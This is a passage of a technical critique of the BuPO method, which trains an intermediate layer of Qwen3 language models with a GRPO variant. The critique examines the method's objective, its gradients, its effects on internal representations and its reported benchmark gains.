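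If feed-forward outputs grow with depth, the measure can pass from positive through zero to negative without any change in what the networks contribute. This growth might also produce the difference between families. Csordás and colleagues found that module outputs in Llama grow more slowly than the stream, so later layers contribute relatively little. In Qwen3 the relative contribution of later layers fell less, which means that their outputs kept closer pace with the stream. Larger outputs near the top would push Qwen3's entropy change below zero, while Llama's could stay positive until much later layers. This conjecture would be easy to test by normalising both vectors and checking whether the three stages and the boundary layer stay where they are.

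The label "integration" is also weakly supported, because an entropy change near zero means only that two distributions are about equally spread out. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same entropy as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, although they favour different tokens. Equal entropies are therefore no evidence that a layer is retrieving stored knowledge.

### Which patterns have other support

The differences between model families are the best supported. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) used a logit lens to compute entropy profiles for 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and found that the profiles grouped by family rather than by size. In four Llama and Gemma models, it also compared changes in entropy with changes in the number of tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability, and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. Entropy therefore tracks how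 many tokens the probability in a logit-lens reading is spread over, but not whether the model is considering those tokens.

Ali and colleagues' Llama profiles end with a late refinement, in line with BuPO's account, but they begin with low entropy and only later reach a high plateau. This contradicts the claim that high early entropy is universal. Ali and colleagues mostly used blank prompts rather than answers to mathematics problems, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, a pattern that depends on the prompt or on how the layers are read would not be universal.

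Cosine similarity gives better evidence than entropy change that Qwen's feed-forward networks do different things at different depths. Tan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, which ignores length, between each network's output and the residual stream it is added to. The output was roughly perpendicular to the stream in the lower layers, tended to oppose it in the middle layers, and reinforced it in the upper layers. Csordás and colleagues found a similar switch from erasing to strengthening around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, and consistent results in the other Llama and Qwen models they tested. The stages therefore look real in Qwen, but less specific to Qwen than the entropy measure suggests.

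The entropy curves do not establish a boundary at layer 6 in particular, or that exploration ends there. Researchers can still use the boundary layer to choose where to train, because they can compute it before training, but justifying that choice requires comparing the scores of models trained at that layer and at others.

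## The training objective for an intermediate layer and how its effect reaches the output

Tan and colleagues train the chosen layer with a variant of GRPO they call internal policy alignment (IPA). It differs from ordinary GRPO only in that the probabilities in the clipped ratio come from π^l instead of π_θ.

### One round of training

In each round, the full model writes eight answers to each of 128 questions, and a program checks all 1,024. Each answer gets an advantage relative to its group. Training then runs the answers back through the network to find the probability that layer l gives to every token. The ratio for each token is

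r^l = π^l(token | question and text so far) / π^l_old(token | question and text so far)

and the objective to maximise is the average, over tokens and answers, of

min( r^l × A, clip(r^l, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

Tan and colleagues list 16 updates per batch of answers. With four mini-batches of 32 questions, that would mean training on each answer four times before the updated model generates new ones.

Suppose layer 6 gives a probability of 0.00002 to a token in a correct answer. Training raises this probability until it reaches 0.000024, where the gradient becomes zero. This limit applies whether the output policy gave the token a probability of 0.99 or 0.1.

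This makes the layer's prediction slow to change. BuPO runs IPA for 30 rounds on Qwen3-4B. If clipping strictly limited growth to a factor of 1.2 per round, a token's probability could grow by a factor of at most 1.2^30, or about 237. A token that starts with a probability of 1 in 150,000 would then end below 0.2%. Clipping does not enforce this limit exactly, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a short phase of IPA may not turn a flat early distribution into a good predictor.

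Clipping in IPA also applies to the wrong distribution if the aim is to keep the model stable. Ordinary GRPO uses clipping to restrain the policy that writes the answers, but IPA uses it to restrain π^l. No term in IPA's objective resists a large change in π_θ, which writes the answers. The only feedback comes indirectly, when a damaged model writes worse answers in the next round.

### What the ratio leaves out

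When one policy generates the answers used to train another, some answers appear more often than the policy being trained would generate them, and others less often. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each answer by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

Tan and colleagues train with verl, a framework that supports this correction. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes a version of PPO with two ratios. The first, the importance weight, compares the reference policy used for clipping with the policy that generated the answers. The second compares the current policy with the reference policy and is clipped to limit the size of each update. IPA limits the update size but has no importance weight.

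| | Ordinary GRPO | IPA |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that writes the answers | π_θ,old | π_θ,old |
| Reference for clipping | π_θ,old | π^l_old |
| Policy in the objective | π_θ | π^l |
| Importance weight needed | 1 | π^l_old / π_θ,old |
| Importance weight used | 1 | 1 |

Tan and colleagues call r^l an importance ratio in the notes to their code. But it compares π^l only with its earlier version, not with the policy that generated the answers, so it does not supply the missing weight. At the first update, r^l is 1 for every token, however unlikely the token is under π^l.

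Adding the missing weight would be impractical. If the output policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and layer 6 is close to uniform over 150,000 tokens, the weight for that token is about 0.000007. Token weights multiply across an answer, so a hundred such tokens would give a weight of about 10^−513. Li warns that even a much milder mismatch, a ratio of 1.1 per token, compounds to nearly 14,000 over a hundred tokens. With the correction, almost every answer would have a negligible effect on training. Leaving it out preserves a usable training signal but changes what training optimises.

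IPA is closer to supervised learning with signed weights. It makes the tokens of good answers more likely under layer l and the tokens of bad answers less likely. The result is not the policy gradient of any policy used to generate tokens, because the objective contains only the probabilities of π^l, which is never sampled from.

### A hidden element of imitation

The mismatch has a consequence that is easy to miss. At some point in an answer, let q(v) be the probability of token v under the output policy and p(v) its probability under π^l. Let A(v) be the average advantage of answers that continue with v, and Ā the average of A(v) over the tokens that π_θ samples. Ignoring clipping and the division by answer length, the average push on the score of token v at the first update is

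ordinary GRPO: q(v) × (A(v) − Ā)

IPA: q(v) × (A(v) − Ā) + Ā × (q(v) − p(v))

IPA and ordinary GRPO share a term that raises the probability of tokens that lead to better answers than the alternatives. IPA's extra term trains the layer to copy the output policy when Ā is positive and to move away from it when Ā is negative. In ordinary GRPO, p and q are the same distribution, so this extra term is zero.

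Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with output probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and layer l gives each token a probability of one third. If the solution is certain to succeed whichever token is chosen, and every advantage is +1, ordinary GRPO has an average push of zero. IPA pushes layer l's three scores by +0.57, −0.25 and −0.31, toward the output policy. If the solution is certain to fail and every advantage is −1, the signs reverse. After an early mistake in a calculation, IPA therefore trains layer l against the correct, ordinary words and brackets that follow.

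At the first token of an answer, Ā is close to zero because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Ā moves away from zero as the answer becomes more clearly right or wrong. Updates from good and bad answers will partly cancel where the contexts are alike, so the amount of imitation that remains must be measured. But a benefit from IPA would not by itself show that layer l had learned from the reward as a policy does, because some of the benefit could come from learning to copy the last layer.

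### How the hidden state moves

Write e_v for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token v. The score of v is the dot product of H^l and e_v, so

log π^l(v) = H^l · e_v − log Σ_w exp(H^l · e_w)

The derivative of the logarithm of the sum is the average of all the rows, each weighted by its token's probability. The gradient is therefore

∂ log π^l(v) / ∂H^l = e_v − Σ_w π^l(w) e_w

Training moves the hidden state toward the sampled token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the layer currently predicts. The advantage multiplies this gradient, so a token from a wrong answer, which has a negative advantage, moves the state in the opposite direction.

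For example, suppose three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the hidden state is (0.5, 0). The scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The average row, weighted by these probabilities, is (0.32, 0.12). If the model sampled the second token, the gradient is (0, 1) − (0.32, 0.12), or (−0.32, 0.88). Adding 0.1 times this gradient to the hidden state raises that token's probability from 0.31 to 0.33.

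The gradient on the sampled token's own score is the advantage multiplied by 1 − π^l(v). In ordinary GRPO, this factor is only 0.01 for a closing bracket to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99. In IPA, it is almost 1 for the same bracket if the distribution at layer 6 is nearly flat. Ordinary GRPO therefore concentrates its updates on the few uncertain tokens in a solution, while IPA on an early layer also makes large updates for tokens that the full model already predicts easily.

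### Which weights change

Layers above l do not affect H^l, so the derivative of the IPA objective with respect to their weights is zero. Applying the objective at layer 6 of Qwen3-4B updates the first six layers, the input embedding and the unembedding matrix E_u. It leaves the other 30 layers unchanged, along with the final normalisation, which π^l does not use.

Within the six layers, attention carries the gradient back to earlier positions in the text. Layer 3 can therefore learn to store information at a word in the question for layer 5 to use a hundred tokens later. Layer 6's hidden state at one position, however, is not used to compute π^6 at any later position, so IPA trains that state only to predict the token that comes next.

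The full model needs more from H^6 than a good next-token prediction. Layers 7 and above read H^6 at all earlier positions, and it may hold information about text much further on. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that models can use newline tokens to plan upcoming text. They suggest that models gather information at punctuation marks because the marks come after the words they summarise. Ordinary reinforcement learning would penalise the loss of such information if it led to wrong answers. The IPA objective has no term for this loss, so training can improve next-token prediction at layer 6 while discarding information that later positions need.

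### Routes to the output

H^l is one of the terms in H^L, so the residual stream carries a change in H^l to the last layer unaltered. The final normalisation then scales the change down. For example, if the last hidden state has a root mean square of 5 and the normalisation's learned weights are 1, an increase of 0.1 in a score difference at layer 6 adds only 0.02 at the output by this route.

The later layers also respond to their new input. This response, ∂S/∂H^l in the earlier formula, can reinforce or oppose the original change.

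Through attention, changes at earlier positions also affect later ones. Near the end of a thousand-token solution, layer 7 can attend to a thousand changed hidden states, as well as those of the question. IPA scores only the answer tokens, but a layer uses the same weights at every position, so training on the answer also changes how the model represents the question.

The unembedding matrix gives IPA a path to the output that bypasses the layers. For a sampled token v, the update moves the row e_v in the direction of H^l, in proportion to A × (1 − π^l(v)). Since the model multiplies its last hidden state by the same matrix, the final score of v changes in proportion to

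A × (1 − π^l(v)) × (H^l · LN(H^L))

If the early and final hidden states point in partly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and tokens from good answers immediately score higher at the output, even if every hidden state stays the same. If they are perpendicular, this route has no effect at that position. Changing the row also changes the token's score everywhere else in the text, which could help or harm.

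Some models also use the unembedding matrix E_u as their input embedding. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters do this, while those with 8, 14 and 32 billion have two separate matrices. In Qwen3-4B, an update to E_u therefore also changes the vector with which each token enters the network. In Qwen3-8B, the input embedding still changes because the gradient reaches it through the lower layers, but updates to the unembedding do not change it. Differences between the two models' results may thus come from this design choice as well as from size.

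Sharing the matrix could also make π^6 in Qwen3-4B tend to favour repeating the current token at the start of IPA training. That token's embedding is still part of the residual stream at layer 6 unless the first six layers have removed it, and a vector usually has a large dot product with itself. IPA may then partly train the model to remove the embedding from the stream.

### Are higher-level representations left alone?

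IPA leaves the weights of the higher layers unchanged, but it changes their activations because it changes their input. For example, a module with a weight of 2 adds 6 to the residual stream when it receives 3 and 7 when it receives 3.5. Tan and colleagues write that IPA strengthens lower layers "without interfering with higher-level representations", which is true only of the weights, and "representation" usually means the activations. IPA also changes E_u, which affects how the model turns its highest hidden state into tokens.

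If the claim were true of activations, IPA could affect the output only through E_u, and improving an early layer could not give later reasoning the better foundation that Tan and colleagues hope for. Their case for BuPO depends on the higher representations changing in a useful way.

### The argument for training from the bottom up

Tan and colleagues hope to get from the sum H^L = H^l + S to a better output policy, but their argument depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

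| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The last hidden state equals H^l plus what the later layers add | True by construction |
| IPA raises layer l's scores for tokens that lead to correct answers | Plausible for small updates, though the imitation term adds other changes |
| The later layers do not cancel the increase | Not guaranteed |
| The final normalisation preserves what remains of it | Dividing by the root mean square cannot reverse a score difference, but the learned weights can |
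| Making these tokens more likely at the output raises the reward | The usual assumption behind GRPO, reasonable for small changes |

The weakness of this objective is that later layers can cancel its effect. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and let h be the better token's score minus the other's at layer l. If the later layers add 1 − 1.5h to this difference, the final difference is 1 − 0.5h. When IPA raises h by 0.1, the final difference therefore falls by 0.05.

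| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference at layer l | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Added by the later layers | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Final score difference | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Better token's probability at layer l | 0.599 | 0.622 |
| Better token's probability at the output | 0.690 | 0.679 |

The early policy has improved but the output has become worse, since raising h by 0.1 made the later layers subtract 0.15 more. Ordinary GRPO would instead lower h on the same answer, because its gradient passes through the later layers.

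More generally, if the later layers add c + kh, the final difference changes by (1 + k) times the change in h. The early improvement reaches the output unchanged when k is 0, shrinks when k is between −1 and 0, and reverses when k is below −1.

### How much do later layers push back?

A negative k is realistic. Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this pattern, nor did GPT-2 or the Phi models. The study did not include Qwen3.

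If two vectors have equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first, which corresponds to a k of −0.2, far from the −1.5 in the example. But averages over whole vectors can hide what happens in particular directions. Patrawala and colleagues examined the derivatives of single layers and found some directions in which the next layer fully cancelled the change, and a smaller set in which it reinforced the change. An improvement written in the cancelled directions would disappear within a layer unless some later layer restored it.

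Their causal experiments make this more relevant to IPA, because when they altered the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. k describes this kind of proportional correction, whereas a fixed correction would be part of the constant c and therefore harmless here. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, a range that would include layer 6 of Qwen3-4B. These results make partial loss likely and complete loss plausible. Full reversal, which would require k to be below −1, remains possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

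*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a better understood case, in which one attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, suppresses repeated words. Given the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for predicting it again, which leaves more probability for "war". For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten the head suppresses most when attending to it. This copy suppression accounted for about 77% of the head's effect on the output.

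This resembles the mechanism in the example, because the head responds to predictions in the same vocabulary directions that IPA trains. If an early layer raises the score of a token already in the text, such a head could subtract more from it. Solutions to mathematics problems constantly repeat variables and numbers, and the repeated token is often the right one. It is unknown whether Qwen3 contains similar heads, and McDougall and colleagues do not report that the head subtracts more than the earlier layers added.

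Later layers can also replace an early prediction by adding new information. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third at the output. The final layer replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the early top predictions across the models. The proposed explanation is that early layers rely on word frequency because they do not yet have enough context. If so, the output depends mostly on c, and a better early prediction would matter little even if k were zero.

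Gupta and colleagues also took a model that was answering a multiple-choice question and replaced its hidden state at the answer position with one from a sentiment task. Pythia still answered with a letter from A to D when the replacement was made in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made in a late one. After an early replacement, the later layers could evidently rebuild the lost state by attending to the question again.

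Given this recovery, an early layer's contribution at one position may leave little trace. The recovery is weaker evidence that later layers would repair damage from IPA, because Gupta and colleagues changed a single position and left the rest of the text intact. IPA changes the hidden states at every position, so the later layers have no unaltered states to draw on. This also makes a useful change more likely to last.

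### What would make the argument work

The IPA objective and the ordinary GRPO objective each have a gradient with respect to the weights that IPA can change. If the dot product of these gradients is positive, a small step along the IPA gradient also improves the ordinary objective. If it is negative, the step makes the ordinary objective worse. The dot product is negative in the two-token example because the methods move h in opposite directions.

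This test includes all the routes to the output and the final normalisation. Researchers could run it on the first batch of answers, before changing the model, and repeat it for each candidate layer. The optimiser that Tan and colleagues use rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so a more exact version would compare the GRPO gradient with the step the optimiser takes. The result would also hold only near the starting point. A layer could help for ten rounds and then do harm as its hidden states moved outside the range that the fixed upper layers can handle.

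BuPO can succeed even if IPA lowers the output policy's reward at first, because ordinary GRPO then trains every layer. The upper layers can adapt to the new hidden states, for instance by correcting them less, and the model could end up learning faster or reaching a higher score. In that case, the benefit would depend on how well the upper layers learn to use the new hidden states, and the sum H^L = H^l + S would explain very little of it.

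## What happens to the representations of a trained early layer

In BuPO, ordinary GRPO follows IPA and can hide IPA's effects by adapting the upper layers. To isolate those effects, Tan and colleagues ran IPA alone on Qwen3-4B for 300 rounds. They used the model's non-thinking mode, in which it answers without long preliminary reasoning. The problems were 5,000 random entries from DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each round used 128 problems with eight answers to each, so the full run covered the set nearly eight times and produced about 307,000 answers.

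### The runs at layers 6, 26 and 35

Tan and colleagues trained layers 6, 26 and 35 in separate runs and compared them with ordinary GRPO. The first two stages of their entropy analysis end at layers 6 and 26, and layer 35 is the model's second-to-last layer.

| Trained layer | Layers above it, which IPA leaves unchanged | What happened to the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | Entropy grew steadily and answers kept an ordinary length |
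| 26 | 10 | Entropy rose and became unstable |
| 35 | 1 | Answers became repetitive and very long |

The result at layer 35 is surprising because its policy should be the closest of the three to the output policy, and IPA there trains nearly the same weights as ordinary GRPO. One possible cause is the missing normalisation, which can make π^35 much more confident than the model. Suppose the output policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, while π^35 gives them 0.99 and 0.01. In a solution that is certain to fail, with an advantage of −1, the imitation term in IPA raises the first token's score by 0.09 and lowers the second's by the same amount. Training on wrong answers would then make an overconfident layer even more confident, and overconfident models tend to repeat themselves.

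Repetition is also hard to undo. An answer that loops until the length limit never states a result, so a group of eight such answers provides no training signal.

At layer 26, entropy starts rising early, since Tan and colleagues also saw a spike in BuPO, where IPA lasts only 30 rounds. The run at layer 6 looks healthiest. They interpret its growing entropy as exploration, which would be welcome because ordinary GRPO tends to make a model's answers too similar. But entropy would also grow if the thirty unchanged layers could no longer process their input well. The ordinary answer lengths rule out a breakdown like the one at layer 35, but not milder damage.

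### Four measurements at layer 6

While training layer 6, Tan and colleagues tracked the similarity of its hidden states to those of later layers, its entropy change, the KL divergence between its policy and later layers' policies, and the perplexity of the output policy. They plot the results as curves but don't give values in the text, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

The paper's main finding is that layer 6 comes to resemble later layers, an effect it calls feature refinement. The paper concludes that IPA makes the lower layers capture "high-level reasoning information" early, which gives the rest of the network a better foundation.

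Similarity between layers of a residual stream needs careful interpretation because the later state is the earlier state plus whatever the layers in between add. Suppose H^6 has length 1 and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 3. If only the length of H^6 changes, its cosine similarity to the later state changes as follows:

| Length of H^6 | Length of what later layers add | Cosine similarity |
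|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.71 |

The similarity more than doubles even though H^6 keeps the same direction and contains no new information. IPA can lengthen H^6 because its objective leaves out the normalisation. To rule out this explanation, Tan and colleagues would need to report the length of H^6 alongside its similarity.

The later hidden states also change during IPA because their input changes. A rise in similarity between layer 6 and the later layers could therefore mean that the later states have moved toward layer 6. Comparing the trained layer 6 with the original model's later layers on the same text would show whether layer 6 has moved toward those layers.

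KL divergence compares the predictions instead of the vectors. It is closer to what IPA trains, but a lower value does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Layer 6 could match later policies more closely by learning which tokens are common in mathematical solutions, or by matching their confidence on tokens it already ranked first.

The entropy change here is the entropy of π^6 minus the entropy of π^5. Unlike the earlier measure for feed-forward networks, it compares two unnormalised readings. IPA changes layer 5 as well as layer 6, so this measure can miss its effect on entropy. If the entropy of both policies fell by two nats, the entropy change would stay the same.

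Of the four measures, only perplexity directly concerns damage to the output, and its meaning depends on the text used. On answers the model has just sampled at temperature 1, the average negative log-probability estimates the model's entropy. An entropy of 0.3 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.35, and 1 nat to 2.72. If Tan and colleagues measured perplexity on such answers, the rising entropy they call exploration and the rising perplexity they call collapse would be almost the same measurement. Perplexity on a fixed set of correct solutions would be more informative, because it would rise only if the model became worse at predicting sensible text.

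### When alignment becomes damage

Tan and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of IPA helps and that too much makes the model collapse. For layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, the limit is between 30 and 50 rounds, since BuPO with 30 rounds of IPA beat ordinary GRPO, while BuPO with 50 scored far below it. The damage may begin before round 30, because the GRPO phase can repair some of it. The limit is also specific to this model and learning rate, and they used only 20 rounds for their other models.

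Thirty rounds cover only 3,840 problems, less than one pass through a set of 5,000, so repeated training on the same problems is unlikely to explain why the useful phase is so short.

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mismatch between the policy that generates the answers and the policy that IPA trains. This explanation is incomplete because the mismatch is present from the first update, and it should shrink at first if π^6 does come to resemble later policies. A more plausible explanation is that the changes accumulate, with every round moving the hidden states and the unembedding matrix further from those that the thirty fixed layers were trained with.

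Researchers could test how much of the damage comes from changes to the unembedding matrix by restoring the original matrix at the output while keeping the trained lower layers and input embedding. If perplexity recovered, those changes would have caused most of the damage, and freezing the matrix during IPA might allow a longer first phase.

### Earlier work on supervising hidden layers

Training hidden layers to predict the final answer is an old idea. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) defines deep supervision as adding supervision at hidden layers to improve the whole network. The best-known early version is the deeply-supervised nets of Lee and colleagues (2015), which classified images. Lee and colleagues attached a simple classifier to every hidden layer and minimised the sum of the final loss and the hidden layers' losses, according to *Training Deeper Convolutional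 Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015).

*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) explains that the added classifiers shorten the error signal's path to the lower layers. It also warns that attaching simple classifiers to the hidden layers of a very deep network can lower its performance. Other researchers were more selective about where to add them. GoogLeNet, an image network, had extra classifiers at only two intermediate layers. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* used the size of the gradients to choose where to add them, noting that features in the lowest layers are very noisy.

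IPA differs from deep supervision in two ways that affect the representations. First, deep supervision keeps the final loss, so the network receives gradients from the last layer as well as the hidden ones, as *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) describes. IPA removes the final loss while it runs. Second, a hidden layer with its own classifier can keep its own way of encoding information, because the classifier is trained to decode it. IPA decodes layer 6 with the model's output matrix, so the layer has to use the output's directions. Some resemblance to later layers would therefore be expected from the objective, whether or not any reasoning has moved.

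Early-exit training is a closer precedent. It prepares a language model to stop partway through its layers so that it can generate text faster. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models to predict the next token from every layer, using one shared output matrix and final normalisation. They also skipped layers at random during training, skipping later layers more often so that the model would rely less on them.

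LayerSkip limits the early losses because applying the loss to all layers at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. It applies the loss to only some layers at each step and gives lower layers much smaller weights. In its Llama 2 7B run, the sixth layer's weight was 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3, while the last layer's was 124. IPA at layer 6 gives layer 6 all the weight and the last layer none.

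The table compares the released Llama models with the same models after this training. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and NaturalQuestions has factual questions with open answers.

| Model and test | Middle layer, before and after | Last layer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, NaturalQuestions (%) | 0.06 → 4.07 | 25.1 → 23.2 |
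| Llama 2 7B, MMLU (%) | 38.9 → 40.2 | 46.0 → 43.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, NaturalQuestions (%) | 0.00 → 4.63 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU (%) | 27.6 → 38.1 | 66.5 → 60.5 |

The middle layers became far better at predicting ordinary text, but they still answered few factual questions correctly. So a layer can learn to produce plausible next tokens without acquiring most of the full model's factual knowledge. Lower perplexity at layer 6 would be equally weak evidence that the layer had learned to reason.

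The last layer of Llama 3 8B lost six points on MMLU even though its perplexity on Wikipedia improved. Perplexity can therefore miss damage to the output, so a flat perplexity curve in the first rounds of IPA would not prove that the model was unharmed. Some of the loss on MMLU may come from the new training text, because the comparison models were not trained on it.

In a fairer comparison, Elhoushi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 24-layer model, with and without their method, to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands. When stopped at layer 12, the model trained with the method produced exactly the right command 77% of the time, while the model trained without it never did. The method lowered the final layer's accuracy by 3%. This shows that training can move a real ability to an earlier layer, at least for a narrow task and a layer halfway up the model.

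Elhoushi and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on 52 billion tokens and applied each layer's loss on one step in eight, or about 6.5 billion tokens per layer. BuPO's 30 rounds of IPA would provide only 0.22 billion tokens, even if every answer reached the limit of 7,168. At this scale, a large change in what layer 6 can compute seems unlikely, and a simpler change in how it encodes its information seems more likely.

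### Three explanations for feature refinement

Tan and colleagues believe that layer 6 starts to carry information the model previously computed only in later layers. In a long calculation, for example, layer 6 might already represent the result of the current step or the method the solution will use next.

Every hidden state at layer 6 may simply have moved toward the directions of common output tokens, such as digits, brackets and equals signs. IPA pushes the hidden state toward the vectors of sampled tokens, and common tokens are sampled most often. The layer could have learned to add much the same vector at every position, whatever the problem.

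For a rough estimate of how large this effect could be, suppose that 1,000 equally frequent tokens make up 80% of the text in solutions, and the remaining 20% is spread evenly over 149,000 others. A uniform prediction has an average negative log-probability of 11.9 nats per token. A fixed prediction that matches these frequencies reduces it to 8.4. If later policies favour the same tokens on average, the KL divergence from them to π^6 also falls by 3.5 nats, although π^6 still makes the same prediction in every context. Each common token's probability must grow by a factor of 120, which would take at least 27 rounds under strict clipping.

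In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from a constant vector, which makes this more plausible. A fixed shift was evidently the easiest way to make early layers look more like predictions.

A third possibility is that the hidden states have collapsed onto a shared direction and lost some of the differences between them. For example, if two unrelated positions have perpendicular states of length 1, adding the same vector of length 2, perpendicular to both, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. If later layers then add a vector of length 3 perpendicular to all of these, each state's similarity to its later version is 0.60, compared with 0.32 without the shared vector, because the shared vector stays in the residual stream.

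A shift toward common tokens is a more likely explanation of the early rounds than collapse. If a direction has the same dot product with every token's row in the unembedding matrix, moving along it raises all scores equally and leaves π^6 unchanged, so the IPA gradient has no component in that direction. Any shared direction that IPA training pushes representations along must therefore raise some tokens' scores more than others', which is a version of the common-token explanation. Collapse in other directions could still occur as a side effect of changing weights that all positions share, but it would fit the later deterioration better than the early improvement.

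### How to tell them apart

The explanations make different predictions, although all three could be partly true.

| Measurement at layer 6 | Reasoning moves earlier | Shift toward common tokens | Collapse onto a shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between states at unrelated positions | Little change | Rises | Rises sharply |
| Similarity to later layers after removing the shared component | Still higher than before training | Close to its original level | Close to its original level or lower |
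| KL divergence to later policies | Falls most where context determines the next token | Falls through better token frequencies | Need not fall |
| Information about later steps of the solution | Increases | Stays about the same | Stays the same or decreases |

The first two rows require only hidden states from the model before and after IPA. Tan and colleagues have released code for training and for the entropy plots, but their repository's guide does not mention code for the similarity or KL measurements, so other researchers would have to write that themselves.

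The last row requires probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states. Researchers would have to train new probes for each model, since a probe trained on one model can fail on another just because the property is encoded differently. Good properties to test would be a number that the solution reaches twenty tokens later, or whether an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. Predicting the next token would not separate the explanations, because IPA trains for that directly. Both models should process the same text, and a model trained with ordinary GRPO should serve as a further comparison. A successful probe would show that the information is present, but it would not show that later layers use it.

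Exchanging part of the layer 6 state between the trained and original models could test whether later layers use the shared component. One could replace the average of the trained states with the average of the original ones and keep the differences between positions. If the trained model's changed behaviour disappeared, the shared component would have caused it. Exchanging the whole state would reveal little. IPA does not alter layers 7 to 36, so feeding the trained layer 6 states into the original upper layers recreates the trained model, except for the unembedding matrix.

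Another exchange would test directly whether reasoning happens at an earlier layer. An experimenter could take two versions of a problem, whose intermediate result is 12 in the first and 15 in the second, and copy the layer 6 states at that step from the first into the second. If the trained model continues as though the result were 12, while the original model does so only when the states are copied at a later layer, the trained model computes the result at an earlier layer.

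To test whether the correctness of the answers matters, researchers could run a control that shuffles the eight advantages within each group and repeats the training. If layer 6 came to resemble later layers just as much, the resemblance could not be evidence of learning to reason. If it resembled them less, the result would be harder to interpret, because shuffled advantages average zero and so cancel the imitation term in IPA along with the reward signal. A second control should therefore give every answer an advantage of +1, which trains layer 6 only to copy the output policy. If that also produced feature refinement, imitation would be enough to explain it.

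Tan and colleagues do not report new probes, activation swaps or a random-reward control. Their measurements could mean that reasoning starts earlier, but they could also reflect a shift toward common tokens, which requires less training and follows more directly from the objective.

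## What intermediate-layer training does to final answers

In BuPO, Tan and colleagues used 30 rounds of IPA on Qwen3-4B and 20 on Qwen3-8B and the two OctoThinker models before switching to ordinary GRPO. Both phases count toward the same total number of rounds, so IPA replaces some of the GRPO training. If the main runs lasted 300 rounds, like the runs with IPA alone, the first phase made up at most a tenth of the training. On the OctoThinker models, the chosen layer is the second-to-last, so those runs are weak evidence about training a layer near the bottom.

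For the tests, the models sampled answers at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, as they did in training. The main score is Avg@K.

### Average scores

Tan and colleagues compare BuPO with GRPO, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and Reinforce++ compares it with rewards across the whole batch. The table gives average scores, in percent, over AMC23, MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25.

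| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Best baseline | BuPO | Gain over GRPO | Gain over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.44 | 55.08 | 55.22 (PPO) | 58.51 | +3.43 | +3.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.49 | 64.23 | 64.23 (GRPO) | 66.36 | +2.13 | +2.13 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 1.68 | 18.58 | 18.58 (GRPO) | 19.59 | +1.01 | +1.01 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 3.75 | 24.11 | 26.43 (Reinforce++) | 27.79 | +3.68 | +1.36 |

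BuPO has the highest average on all four models. On OctoThinker-8B, its lead over the best baseline, Reinforce++, is less than half its lead over GRPO, which did poorly there. The baselines are also inconsistent across models. On Qwen3-4B, Reinforce++ ended at 45.03, below the untrained model. All the algorithms used the same hyperparameters, apart from a separate learning rate for PPO's second network, and settings that suit one algorithm can work badly for another. Better tuning of the baselines could erase a lead of one or two points.

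The averages also weight each test equally, although MATH500 has 500 questions, AMC23 has 40 and each AIME has 30. The results change considerably if every question counts equally.

| Model | Gain over GRPO, tests weighted equally | Gain over GRPO, questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.1 | +0.2 |
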